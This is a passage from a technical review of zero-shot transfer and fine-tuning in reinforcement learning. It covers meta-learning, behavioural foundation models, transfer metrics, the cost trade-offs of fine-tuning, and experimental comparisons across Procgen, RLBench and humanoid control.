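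Chapman and colleagues prove that if the Q-values for the altered dynamics are within $\delta$ of the true ones, a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal on the altered tasks is within $2\delta + 2\epsilon$ of optimal on the true ones. Their bound on $\delta$ holds only when the discount factor is small. The discount factor must be below 0.5 if small differences in state neither grow nor shrink from one step to the next and the policy's actions change as fast as the state does. Most applications use 0.9 or more, so the theory doesn't cover them, but the paper reports that the method generalises about as well as domain randomisation in experiments.

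### Ignoring most of the image

Agents that work from images often fail because they rely on irrelevant details. Some methods add a network that masks parts of the image before it reaches the policy. But the masking network still takes the whole image as input, so a new background may cause it to hide the wrong parts.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, build the mask into the policy. Their network divides the image into patches and uses attention, in which each patch gathers information from the others. For each pair of patches, the network decides whether to allow that connection. In the first layer, the decision depends only on those two patches, so a change elsewhere in the image can't affect it. An extra loss pushes the network to use only a small share of the possible paths from its input to its output:

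$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{possible paths}}\right)^2\right]$$

Horsch and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, or 5% of the paths. They trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and tested on 100 others, with ten runs per method. Sparse attention generalised significantly better than both standard PPO and a policy that masks the input image. The improvement was large in Dodgeball, where the next move depends mainly on a few nearby objects. The assumption suits mazes less well, because an agent may need almost the whole layout to choose its next step.

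### Learning how the policy should change

In an inductive task family, where a fixed rule turns each task into the next, an agent can learn a rule for changing its policy. GenRL, the 2024 method that moved the bottom half of a block tower after training on the top half, applies the rule directly to the weights of the policy network:

$$[\pi_{i+1}] = \kappa_1 \odot [\pi_i] + \kappa_0$$

Here $[\pi_i]$ is the list of weights for task $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a weight is 2 in the first task and its entries in $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ are 1.1 and 0.1, it becomes 2.3 in the second task and 2.63 in the third. GenRL learns $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ by trying small random changes and keeping those that help, with most emphasis on the training tasks where the policies do worst. Without multiplying by $\kappa_1$, the average success rate on the training tasks stayed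 near 20%, compared with almost 100% for the full rule.

Subramanian and colleagues measured how far the rule extrapolates by training on six tasks and applying it to later ones. They counted a task as solved if the policy succeeded in at least 90% of 1,000 attempts. One test counted the further tasks solved in a family where a simulated car drives to a goal.

| What moves from task to task | No obstacle | With an obstacle |
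|---|---|---|
| The start | 116 | 59 |
| The goal | 21 | 15 |
| The start and the goal | 13 | 8 |

The impressive figure of 116 comes from the easiest family. Because the goal is fixed, the car can head for the same place from every start, so the policy hardly has to change. GenRL did worse on longer tasks, solving only five further tasks when the car had to visit five places in order. In families where a pole gets longer or a pendulum gets heavier, it solved 10 to 14 tasks beyond the five it trained on.

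These numbers come from the best of five training checkpoints, chosen by their results on the unseen tasks. Results varied widely between checkpoints. In the easiest family, GenRL solved 116 further tasks after 200 iterations, 15 after 800 and 109 after 1,000. A user without access to the later tasks couldn't know when to stop training. Small errors also compound, because GenRL applies the rule again for each new task. If an entry of $\kappa_1$ is 1.01 when it should be 1, the corresponding weight is about 2.7 times too large after 100 tasks.

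GenRL also becomes less stable as it trains on more tasks, because the rewards from different tasks favour conflicting changes to the rule. Its 2026 successor, DIBS, first trains a separate policy for each training task, with a penalty that keeps each policy's weights close to those of the previous policy. It then fits the rule to generate policies that imitate the trained ones. In one drone environment, removing the penalty cut the number of unseen tasks solved from 26 to 3, because unrelated policies can solve neighbouring tasks equally well, and no simple rule connects such policies.

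Subramanian and colleagues found that, across all their benchmarks, DIBS solved 6.19 times as many unseen tasks as GenRL. These tasks all lay between training tasks, so the result doesn't show that DIBS extrapolates further. DIBS also solved 3.04 times as many as VariBAD, which infers the task from experience, although VariBAD did slightly better when there was only one place to reach. They didn't compare DIBS with the obvious alternative, a policy that receives the goal's position as input.

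### Adapting without changing the weights

VariBAD is a meta-reinforcement-learning method. Some agents trained with such methods keep their weights fixed on the new task and adapt only through memory. In the epistemic POMDP view, an agent that remembers its failures may be able to correct them.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues introduced an early example in *RL²* (2016). Their recurrent network receives its last action and reward along with each observation. It keeps its memory across several episodes of one task and clears it when the task changes. Training maximises the total return over all these episodes, so exploring in the first is worthwhile if it improves the later ones. The agent had two episodes in each first-person maze. In the smaller mazes, its successful runs averaged about 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second.

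PEARL (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) keeps a probability distribution over possible tasks. It draws one guess from the distribution, acts on it for a whole episode, and then updates the distribution using what happened. It adapted within a few episodes and needed 20 to 100 times fewer meta-training steps than earlier methods. However, it was tested on narrow families of tasks, in which simulated robots had to run in a different direction, at a different speed, or with different physical properties.

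DeepMind's AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained on a far broader range of tasks. They took place in a simulated 3D world with around $10^{40}$ possible combinations of layouts, goals and rules. Some rules were hidden, such as which two objects combine to make a third, so the agent had to experiment. AdA used a transformer as its memory, and an automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. It trained with one to six attempts per task, and in tests on new tasks it kept improving over as many as 13 attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. Although the tasks varied widely, they all used the same body, controls and physics.

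In-context reinforcement learning gets a similar ability from recorded data. Laskin, Wang and colleagues proposed one such method, algorithm distillation, in 2022. It trains a transformer to predict each next action in the complete histories of agents learning various tasks. On a new task, the transformer predicts its next action from its own history, so its behaviour improves from episode to episode. The method requires training records from agents that improved.

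*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) relaxes this requirement. Its transformer imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. Each action's weight is $\exp(A/\eta)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much more the action earns than the recorded policy's average from that state, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.22, and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.82.

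The tasks in these tests vary much less than AdA's. One test uses 35 target speeds for training and five for testing. In another, the agent searches a ten-by-ten room for a goal it can't see, with 80 goal squares for training and 20 held out. A systematic search of the room takes at most 99 moves, and an agent that remembers the goal's location could then walk straight to it in every later episode. An agent that takes many episodes to find the goal is therefore far from the best possible in-context learner, even on this simple task.

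Ndir and colleagues wrote in 2024 that meta-trained agents still needed many thousands of steps to solve test tasks reliably. AdA's weights never change, but its 13 attempts don't count as zero-shot transfer under Kirk and colleagues' definition. On a physical robot, those attempts take as long as 13 attempts during fine-tuning.

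## How to count the cost of zero-shot reuse and of fine-tuning

A fair comparison of zero-shot reuse and fine-tuning has to measure six things separately: pretraining, information about the new task, computation at test time, interaction with the new task, gradient updates, and the return an agent loses while it adapts. Counting only training steps would leave out the attempts that an agent like AdA makes on a new task and the computation that a planner needs.

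| Form of reuse | Information about the new task | Computation | Practice on the new task | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on many tasks | A goal or instruction, if the policy takes one | One network pass per action | None | None |
| Behavioural foundation model | A reward formula or labelled states | One regression or average per task | None | None |
| Stored policies with successor features | Reward weights | All policies evaluated at every step | None | None |
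| Planning in a model | A reward formula | A search at every step | None | None |
| Memory across episodes | Rewards received while acting | One network pass per action | A few episodes | None |
| Fine-tuning | Rewards received while acting | Many training updates | Thousands to millions of steps | Many |

Every row also has a pretraining cost.

### Specifying the task

A behavioural foundation model needs no practice on a new task, but it does need the reward for a large sample of states. Computing these rewards takes very little time if the reward is a formula and the states are already stored. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduces FB-CPR, which controls a simulated humanoid by combining forward-backward representations with imitation of human motion recordings. For a new reward, FB-CPR took about 7 seconds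 to label the stored states and 3 seconds to compute the task vector.

Labelling takes much longer if a person has to do it. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, followed standard practice by using 50,000 labelled states for their reference agent. At five seconds per label, a person would need 69 hours to label them. They also point out that it can be hard to judge from a single camera image whether a robot has succeeded.

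OpTI-BFM collects rewards by acting. After each step, it updates a least-squares estimate of the task vector and a region around it that probably contains the correct one. It then looks for the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable task vector in that region. If the policy does well, the agent has found a good behaviour, and if not, the low rewards shrink the region. On 12 simulated locomotion tasks, OpTI-BFM matched the reference agent within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. It needed a tenth of the labels, but it had to practise on the new task to get them. Whether that is a saving depends on how hard labels are to obtain compared with steps.

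The agent also earns less while it is still working out the task. Rupf and colleagues measure this loss as regret:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(G_k^{*} - G_k\right)\right]$$

Here $G_k$ is the agent's return in episode $k$, and $G_k^*$ is the return it would have earned with the correct task vector. If the agent would earn 800 per episode with the correct vector but instead earns 300, 500, 650, 750 and 800, its regret after five episodes is 1,000.

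Regret provably grows at most in proportion to $d\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the length of the task vector. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward that the features can express. It covers only the version of the method that changes its task vector between episodes. In the experiments, this version improved more slowly than the one that changes it at every step.

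### Spreading the cost of pretraining

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, remark that zero-shot reinforcement learning is easy if practicality doesn't matter. A designer could list every possible reward function to some precision, learn the best policy for each, and look up the right one for each new task. In the four-by-four grid, with ten possible reward levels for each of the 16 squares, the list would have $10^{16}$ entries. A new task would then need almost no further computation, but only because the designer had learned every policy in advance.

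Real pretraining takes far fewer resources than that, but still a lot. FB-CPR trained for 30 million environment steps and 3 million gradient updates. At 30 actions per second, the environment steps amount to more than 11 days of simulated movement. Training also used about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

If pretraining takes $P$ steps and the agent is used for $N$ tasks, each task's share is $P/N$ steps. Tirinzoni and colleagues pretrained FB-CPR for 30 million steps and tested it on 45 reward functions, so each function's share was about 667,000 steps. They compared it with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, by training a new TD3 agent for each reward function. They state a budget of 30 million steps for online algorithms, so 45 separate agents would take 1.35 billion steps.

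FB-CPR earned 61% of TD3's return on average, though the TD3 figure takes the best of five runs for each task, which makes the gap look somewhat bigger. Giving up that much return might well be worth a 45-fold saving in steps for someone with 45 tasks, but for someone with a single task, pretraining saves no steps and probably gives a worse policy. Additional tasks lower each task's share of the pretraining steps only if the agent can do them, and FB-CPR struggled with movements on the ground, which were very different from its motion recordings.

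### Where zero-shot ends

Di Ventura and colleagues say they exclude fine-tuning and planning because both produce policies that the pretrained representation did not already contain. Fine-tuning does this with new data, and planning does it by working out the consequences of actions in a model.

They compare any other computation with instant extraction, where the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of policies in the representation. They suggest classifying other methods by how far they are from this standard, which works well for some methods and badly for others.

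**Reward regression** meets the criterion, because fitting a reward to 50 features takes the same amount of computation however many policies the network represents. But the criterion covers only computation, and regression also needs data. Touati and colleagues call a method "truly zero-shot" if it receives the reward as an explicit function, and "few-shot, zero-planning" if it receives samples of rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) uses "zero-shot" for both. Touati and colleagues' stricter wording seems better when someone has had to label thousands of states.

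The line between regression and training is also unclear. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) start from the least-squares task vector and improve it with 500 gradient steps. One term of the loss widens the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, and another keeps the predictions close to the original fit. The network's weights do not change, the agent takes no steps in the environment, and the calculation takes about a second on one graphics card.

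Tu and colleagues reasonably call this zero-shot. Inference and fine-tuning differ in the data they use, not in whether they take gradient steps, since least squares can itself be solved by gradient descent. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) also adjust only the task vector and keep the policy network frozen, but their method counts as fine-tuning here because it uses rewards from new episodes.

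**Search over stored policies.** An agent that uses generalised policy improvement fails the test of instant extraction because each extra policy adds work. Yet with four stored policies, four actions and 50 features, it needs only 800 multiplications per step. The method of Tu and colleagues passes the test, although it takes a second on a graphics card. The test concerns how the amount of computation grows, but a user usually cares more about how much is needed.

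A search can also pass if its budget is fixed in advance. OpTI-BFM, for example, tries 128 candidate task vectors at each step, however many policies its network encodes. Even the list of $10^{16}$ policies would pass if the position of the right entry could be read directly from the reward, because pretraining doesn't count.

Di Ventura and colleagues are fairly lenient towards searches over stored policies, reasoning that they only select among behaviours the agent already has. This isn't quite true of generalised policy improvement, which can produce a route that none of the stored policies would take, as with the televisions and balls. If planning is excluded because it produces new behaviour, that reason partly applies to generalised policy improvement too.

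Touati and colleagues also rule out planning in a learned model. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows it if the model was learned from the training tasks, because the definition restricts data and training but not computation.

For a user, the main drawback of planning is that the computation must be repeated in every episode. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested MPPI, a planner that used the simulator itself as its model. It scored about 18% higher than FB-CPR but took at least 30 minutes per 300-step episode, which is ten seconds of movement. FB-CPR needed ten seconds of preparation and then two seconds per episode. Over 100 episodes, FB-CPR would take three and a half minutes and the planner at least 50 hours. These times depend heavily on the implementation, and in a small grid a planner would find its route almost at once. With a learned model in place of the simulator, MPPI did poorly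 on all the tasks.

Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot transfer does not restrict how a policy adapts within an episode. Like a policy with memory, a learning algorithm turns past observations and rewards into actions, so an agent could update its weights throughout a test episode and still satisfy the definition.

The boundary then depends on when the environment resets. Rupf and colleagues ran OpTI-BFM in a single episode of 30,000 steps, in which a simulated walker had to follow a changing target speed. Learning within that episode would be allowed, but the same learning spread over 30 episodes of 1,000 steps would not, even though it would use the same amount of interaction.

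Adaptation within an episode is easier to account for, because any steps the agent spends finding out what to do lower its return in that episode and are therefore already reflected in its zero-shot score. For the other borderline methods, listing the labels, time and steps they used is more informative than calling them "zero-shot".

### Measures of transfer

Once the costs are known, the benefit also has to be measured, and there are several ways to do it. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five measures that compare a pretrained agent with a fresh one as both learn the same new task:

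- The jumpstart is the pretrained agent's advantage before either agent has trained on the task.
- Time to threshold is how long each agent takes to reach a chosen level of return.
- Asymptotic performance is the level at which each agent's return finally settles.
- Total reward is the area under the learning curve.
- The transfer ratio is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the fresh agent's curve.

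These measures can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose a pretrained agent starts with a return of 5, improves steadily to 7 over 2,000 episodes and then levels off. A fresh agent starts at 0, improves steadily to 9 over 9,000 episodes and then levels off too.

| Measure | Pretrained agent | Fresh agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial return | 5 | 0 |
| Episodes to reach a return of 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
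| Episodes to reach a return of 8 | Never | 8,000 |
| Final return | 7 | 9 |
| Total return over 10,000 episodes | 68,000 | 49,500 |
| Total return over 30,000 episodes | 208,000 | 229,500 |

Pretraining would look excellent in a paper that reported the jumpstart and the time to reach a return of 6, but harmful in one that reported the final return. The pretrained agent has the higher total return up to episode 19,250, and the fresh agent has the higher total after that. So the right measure depends on how long the agent will be in use and what return is good enough.

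Another problem with the transfer ratio is that it changes when a constant is added to every episode's return. Over 10,000 episodes the ratio is $18{,}500/49{,}500$, or 37%. If the designer adds a bonus of 10 to every episode, whatever the agent does, the difference between the agents stays the same but the ratio falls to 12%. A ratio from one environment therefore can't be compared directly with a ratio from another.

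Of the five, only the jumpstart applies to an agent that never trains on the new task. Taylor and Stone criticise it for leaving out learning, which is fair if the agent will learn. It also understates how useful a frozen agent can be. In this example, an agent frozen at a return of 5 would earn 50,000 over the first 10,000 episodes, slightly more than the fresh agent earns while learning to do much better.

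The figures in the table exclude pretraining. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting only the time spent on the new task, which treats earlier training as a sunk cost, and counting the total. If pretraining took 5,000 episodes, the pretrained agent's total time to reach a return of 6 is also 6,000 episodes, and its advantage on that measure disappears. Spread over ten tasks, the same pretraining adds only 500 episodes to each. Most of the methods in their 2009 survey had a person choose the earlier tasks, yet the papers' results did not include the time spent on them.

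### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Someone who already has a trained agent must instead decide whether to fine-tune it or leave it alone. The resources used for pretraining don't affect this decision, because they are the same either way.

Let $J_0$ be the frozen agent's average return per episode. Fine-tuning takes $m$ episodes, with an average return of $A$. The fine-tuned agent then runs for $E$ more episodes, with an average return of $J_1$. Let $C$ be any additional cost of interaction during fine-tuning, such as wear on a robot or the wages of the person who resets it, in the same units as the return.

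Over all $m + E$ episodes, the frozen agent earns $(m + E)J_0$, and the fine-tuned agent earns $mA + EJ_1 - C$. Fine-tuning is the better choice if

$$mA + EJ_1 - C > (m + E)J_0$$

which rearranges to

$$E(J_1 - J_0) > m(J_0 - A) + C$$

The left side is what the agent gains after fine-tuning, and the right side is what it loses during fine-tuning plus the cost of interaction.

Suppose a frozen agent has a return of 6 per episode. Fine-tuning takes 2 million steps in episodes of 500 steps, so $m = 4{,}000$. The return averages 4 during fine-tuning and is 8 afterwards. With no additional price, the agent loses 2 per episode relative to the frozen agent during fine-tuning, or 8,000 in total, and gains 2 per episode afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore gives a higher total return only if the agent runs for more than 4,000 further episodes.

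Changing one quantity at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Further episodes needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Return after fine-tuning is 7, not 8 | 8,000 |
| Return during fine-tuning is 2, not 4 | 8,000 |
| Frozen agent's return is 7, not 6 | 12,000 |
| Fine-tuning takes 500,000 steps, not 2 million | 1,000 |
| Each fine-tuning episode has an added price of 1 | 6,000 |

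Of the changes that make fine-tuning less attractive, a higher return from the frozen agent, $J_0$, has the largest effect, because it leaves more to lose during fine-tuning and less to gain afterwards. If fine-tuning doesn't eventually raise the return above $J_0$, no number of later episodes will make up for a loss. Any later improvement is a net gain if the return never falls below $J_0$ during fine-tuning and interaction carries no separate penalty. However, Sikchi and colleagues often saw an initial drop when they fine-tuned whole policy networks, so it would be unwise to assume that the return won't fall.

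The loss during fine-tuning also counts only if the agent could have been doing useful work. If a company fine-tunes a copy in a simulator while the original keeps working, the term $m(J_0 - A)$ disappears and only $C$ remains. $C$ can still be substantial. Sikchi and colleagues propose two methods, ReLA and LoLA, which ran at about 14 and 2,200 frames per second respectively on their hardware. If each frame is one step, 2 million steps would take about 40 hours with ReLA and 15 minutes with LoLA. But LoLA needs to restart the environment from arbitrary earlier states, which is simple in a simulator and may be impossible with a real robot.

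Users rarely know exactly how long they will need an agent, but because the rule is linear in $E$, they can use the average. Suppose a task has a 90% chance of lasting for 1,000 further episodes and a 10% chance of lasting for 50,000. The average is 5,900, which is above the threshold of 4,000, so fine-tuning is better on average, even though it will turn out worse than zero-shot reuse nine times out of ten. Someone who can't tolerate the likely loss might sensibly decide against it.

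The decision can also change partway through. After 3,000 of the 4,000 fine-tuning episodes, the return already lost is the same whether fine-tuning continues or stops. If the last 1,000 episodes will also average 4 and the improvement comes only at the end, finishing gives more total return than stopping if the agent will then run for more than 1,000 episodes.

All of this assumes that a higher return is worth having. Tirinzoni and colleagues showed 50 people clips of the simulated humanoid. The viewers judged that FB-CPR and TD3 completed the reward-based tasks about equally often, despite TD3's much higher returns, and found FB-CPR's movements more human-like in 83% of comparisons. For a user who shared the viewers' preferences, the true value of $J_1 - J_0$ could be close to zero or negative.

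The user can easily measure $J_0$ by running the frozen agent for a while, but cannot measure $m$, $A$ or $J_1$ for the new task before fine-tuning starts. The user therefore has to estimate them from earlier experiments on similar tasks.

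## What experiments show about fine-tuning and zero-shot reuse

In 2022, Mandi and colleagues suspected that meta-learning had beaten plain fine-tuning only because researchers had tested both on variations of the training tasks. To check this, they trained one agent on many tasks at once, fine-tuned it on each new task, and compared it with agents from three meta-learning methods and agents trained from scratch. The tasks came from the video game CoinRun, the robot benchmark RLBench and Atari games.

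### Fine-tuning and meta-learning on new tasks

CoinRun is a Procgen platform game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a gold coin. Mandi and colleagues pretrained every agent for 100 million environment steps on a set of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the multi-task agent on each of 20 held-out levels for 2 million steps. They compared this approach with Reptile and RL². Reptile looks for weights that adapt quickly by repeatedly training a copy on a single level for a few updates, then moving the shared weights part of the way towards the copy's. RL² adapts only through its memory.

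Fine-tuning the multi-task agent gave the fastest rise in return and the highest final return with every size of training set. Reptile also improved on the new levels, but less. RL² did not improve, even after 2 million steps on each new level. It had learned to play its training levels, though, earning a return of 7.8 when trained on 10,000 of them, slightly more than the multi-task agent's 7.5.

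A larger training set raised the multi-task agent's zero-shot return on the held-out levels. It also improved the results of fine-tuning, which then clearly outperformed training from scratch. As the training set grew, the agent's return on its training levels fell from 9.7 to 8.0 and then to 7.5, out of a maximum of 10. Of the three agents, the one with the highest training return was therefore the worst for reuse.

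Pretraining and fine-tuning on 20 levels took 140 million steps in total, whereas training the fresh agents took 40 million, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining saved steps overall. With the same total, each fresh agent could have trained for 7 million steps instead of 2 million. Pretraining looks much better over a thousand levels, because it then adds only 100,000 steps per level.

RLBench was a harder test, since the objects and the goals both change from task to task. The simulated arm works from camera images and gets a reward only for finishing the task. Mandi and colleagues held out one task at a time and trained on ten others, with five demonstrations of each. The multi-task agents succeeded in 61% to 69% of attempts on their training tasks, but their zero-shot success on the held-out task varied enormously:

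| Held-out task | Zero-shot success |
|---|---|
| Push a button | 63% |
| Pick up a cup | 36% |
| Turn on a lamp | 3% |
| Take the lid off a saucepan | 0% |
| Pick up and lift a block | 0% |

Pushing a button requires little more than reaching the right object, which probably explains why it transferred so well. The 21% average is almost useless for predicting performance on any one of these tasks.

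With no demonstrations of the new task, the fine-tuned multi-task agent did about as well as the fine-tuned Reptile agent, and both did much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. One or two demonstrations helped the agent trained from scratch a lot but the pretrained agents only slightly, so pretraining partly removed the need for a person to demonstrate each new task.

PEARL started with about the same success as the other pretrained agents and did not improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that its training tasks looked so different from one another that PEARL never needed to infer the task from its experience, and so never learned to. PEARL did adapt when they changed only the colour of a button. But every method could already press buttons of unseen colours without adapting, which supports their argument that variations of a single task are too easy a test.

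The algorithm first picks a rough region of the scene, then zooms in to choose the gripper's exact position. Fine-tuning only the second stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both, so the agent could apparently reuse what it had learned about which object to approach but had to relearn how to handle it.

On Atari, pretraining helped very little. The agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others, including Pong and Ms Pac-Man. Agents trained from scratch were competitive on all five. The Reptile agent pretrained on ten games learned Assault faster than an agent trained from scratch but did worse on Ms Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Mandi and colleagues suspect that Atari games have too little in common for transfer. They may be right, but the pretrained agents may also have learned too little to transfer. Their pretraining lasted only 1 million steps, which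 over ten games is 100,000 steps per game, no more than an agent trained from scratch got on its single game.

Variants of one Atari game are more alike than separate games are. Several games for the original console came with official variants, such as Space Invaders with invisible invaders. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues tested transfer between these variants in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022). Agents trained on the basic game sometimes transferred zero-shot, but success depended heavily on which changes a variant combined. Fine-tuning the agents' value networks worked better than training from scratch in most cases.

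### Why return often drops when fine-tuning starts

An agent that starts out competent on a new task often gets worse during fine-tuning before it improves. Many fine-tuning algorithms train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates their Q-values. The actor learns to favour actions with high estimated Q-values, so inaccurate estimates can quickly ruin a good actor.

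The simplest case is a pretrained actor with a new critic. The critic's first estimates are close to random, and the actor's updates depend on them. A pretrained critic can also become inaccurate, because it learned from recorded data and now receives data from the agent's own behaviour. After a few episodes, the new data cover only a small part of the task, and training on them can distort the critic's estimates elsewhere. The actor then shifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

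Value estimates that are too low can also reduce the agent's return during fine-tuning. Methods that learn from recorded data often deliberately lower the estimates for actions outside the data, so that the agent doesn't pursue rewards that may not exist. Suppose the pretrained agent's usual action earns 10, but the agent estimates its value at 4. During fine-tuning, the agent tries another action that earns 6 and correctly learns this value. This update makes it prefer the second action, so its return falls from 10 to 6. It recovers only after it tries the first action again and raises that estimate.

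In 2023, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues proposed calibrating the values during pretraining as a remedy. Their method prevents an estimate from falling below the return of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If the reference policy's return is 8, the estimate for the usual action can't fall to 4, which would make an action worth 6 look better.

A simpler method is a warm start, in which the agent first runs its pretrained policy without updates, for example for 5,000 steps, and begins training once it can learn from these steps. The critic then has some data about the behaviour it has to evaluate before it starts to guide the actor. Zhou, Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a warm start can replace keeping the old dataset, which may be very large.

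Forgetting can lower the return even when the critic is accurate. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues studied tasks with parts that the agent doesn't reach at first. For example, in a game with two rooms, a pretrained agent might handle the second room well but keep failing in the first, so all the early fine-tuning data come from the first room. Each update changes weights that the agent uses in both rooms. By the time it gets through the first room, it may have forgotten how to handle the second and lost the advantage of pretraining.

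Forgetting during fine-tuning is worse in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the agent's skill determines which data it collects. The usual remedies are to keep training on some old data or to penalise the agent for moving away from its pretrained policy. Using these methods, Wołczyk and colleagues scored over 10,000 points in the dungeon game NetHack, about twice the previous record for a neural network.

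Protecting old skills is worthwhile if the new task will require them later, but otherwise it can slow learning. In their RLBench experiments, Mandi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the new and old tasks together worked less well than fine-tuning on the new task alone. The new task probably required some of the network capacity used for the old ones.

### Searching the task vector instead of the weights

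A behavioural foundation model can adapt to a task without any change to its policy network. Sikchi and colleagues start from the task vector that the model computes from the reward, $z_r$, and improve it using the agent's experience on the task. This means searching over at most a few hundred numbers instead of the policy network's millions of weights. Every $z$ the search visits also selects a policy learned during pretraining, so the agent is less likely to end up with useless behaviour.

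Their first method, ReLA, has a critic, but most of it comes ready-made. The model's features usually can't express the new reward $r$ exactly, so there is a difference between $r$ and the closest reward they can express, $\hat r$. The value of a policy splits in the same way:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\hat r}(s,a)$$

The first term uses the successor features from pretraining, which stay frozen. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns the second term from practice.

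In the earlier fork, going left to the apple is worth 0.81 and going right to the pear is worth 0.72. Suppose the left path also crosses a puddle on its second step, with a penalty of 0.2. The features count only fruit, so the frozen term still values the left path at 0.81, and the small critic needs to learn only the missing −0.18. The sum is 0.63, which is less than 0.72, so ReLA changes $z$ towards policies that go right.

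LoLA, the other method, trains no critic at all. It draws several task vectors near its current best guess, starts each from the same state, and runs each for a fixed number of steps. The score of a vector is the reward it collected plus the frozen model's estimate of what would follow:

$$R(s_0, z) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} + \gamma^n \times (\text{estimated value after } n \text{ steps})$$

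LoLA compares each score with the average of the others. If five vectors score 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, the first is 2.5 above the average of the other four and the last is 2.5 below it. The guess then moves towards the first vector and away from the last. All five runs began in the same state, so none of the difference in scores comes from the starting state.

Removing LoLA's frozen estimate made little difference. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Sikchi and colleagues used, LoLA multiplies the estimate by 0.13 after 100 steps and by 0.006 after 250. LoLA is therefore close to plain trial and error over task vectors.

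The experiments tested both methods on 64 tasks. Nineteen involved a simulated walker, cheetah, quadruped or moving point, and used three models trained on recorded exploration (FB, HILP and a related method, PSM). The other 45 were the humanoid tasks of FB-CPR. The two methods improved on the zero-shot policy by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA gained about 10% on the smaller robots and about 40% on the humanoid in 20 episodes. For the humanoid, 20 episodes are 6,000 steps, or 200 seconds of movement.

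If the 40% gain applies to the average return, it would raise FB-CPR from 61% to about 85% of TD3's return. That would close more than half of the gap with a tiny fraction of TD3's training.

When Sikchi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole policy network, the return fell much more sharply than when they adjusted only the task vector. They used the zero-shot policy as TD3's actor, with and without a warm start. On the humanoid, which has 69 action dimensions, every version that updated the whole policy collapsed within a few steps and did not recover quickly. LoLA's return rose steadily on average in all domains. ReLA's did so on the humanoid, but it fell at first on the smaller robots, mostly because of the moving point.

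The collapse is a reason to be wary of one common recipe, but it doesn't prove that full fine-tuning must fail. A standard protection against forgetting is to penalise the actor for moving away from its pretrained policy, and none of the TD3 versions did this. Sikchi and colleagues mention the penalty as a possible solution but did not test it.

Their results also change how to interpret zero-shot scores. If a better $z$ exists for the same frozen network, the model already contained a better policy that the calculation from the reward did not find. To find out why, they searched for $z$ from a random start over 3 million steps, once with the true reward and once with the approximation that the features could represent. The true reward consistently gave better policies. With the approximate reward, learning in the environment sometimes made the agent worse than its zero-shot policy. Part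 of the zero-shot loss therefore comes from task information that is lost when the model turns the reward into a vector. ReLA, starting from $z_r$, did better in 200 episodes than the random start did in 3 million steps, so the zero-shot vector is still a very useful starting point.

LoLA's steady improvement depends on resetting the environment to chosen states, which may be impossible with a real robot. In all the settings that Sikchi and colleagues tried, at least half of these states came from the middle of earlier episodes. ReLA needs no such resets, so its results, including the initial drop in performance, are more relevant to physical robots.

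### Starting from a model that learned from poor data

The models in those experiments had learned from data with wide coverage. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) instead pretrained models on 100,000 steps from a dataset with poor coverage, then continued their training on a much better exploration dataset. After 250,000 learning steps, they did no better than models trained on the better dataset from the beginning. Jeen concluded that retraining from scratch is currently the better strategy.

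This was closer to a second round of pretraining than to practice on one new task. He also tried fine-tuning through interaction, but after 250,000 steps no method had consistently improved on its starting performance. ReLA and LoLA needed less practice than that for their gains on every robot.

Bad value estimates may be part of the reason. Jeen trained FB to move a point through a maze and found that its predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and less varied, while its actual returns stayed low. Such a model starts out overestimating the value of actions that don't work, and fine-tuning then has to correct these estimates one by one. Jeen's own variant of FB lowers the values of actions outside the data, which improved zero-shot performance. But calibration is meant to limit this kind of pessimism, so the variant could start fine-tuning with values that are too low.

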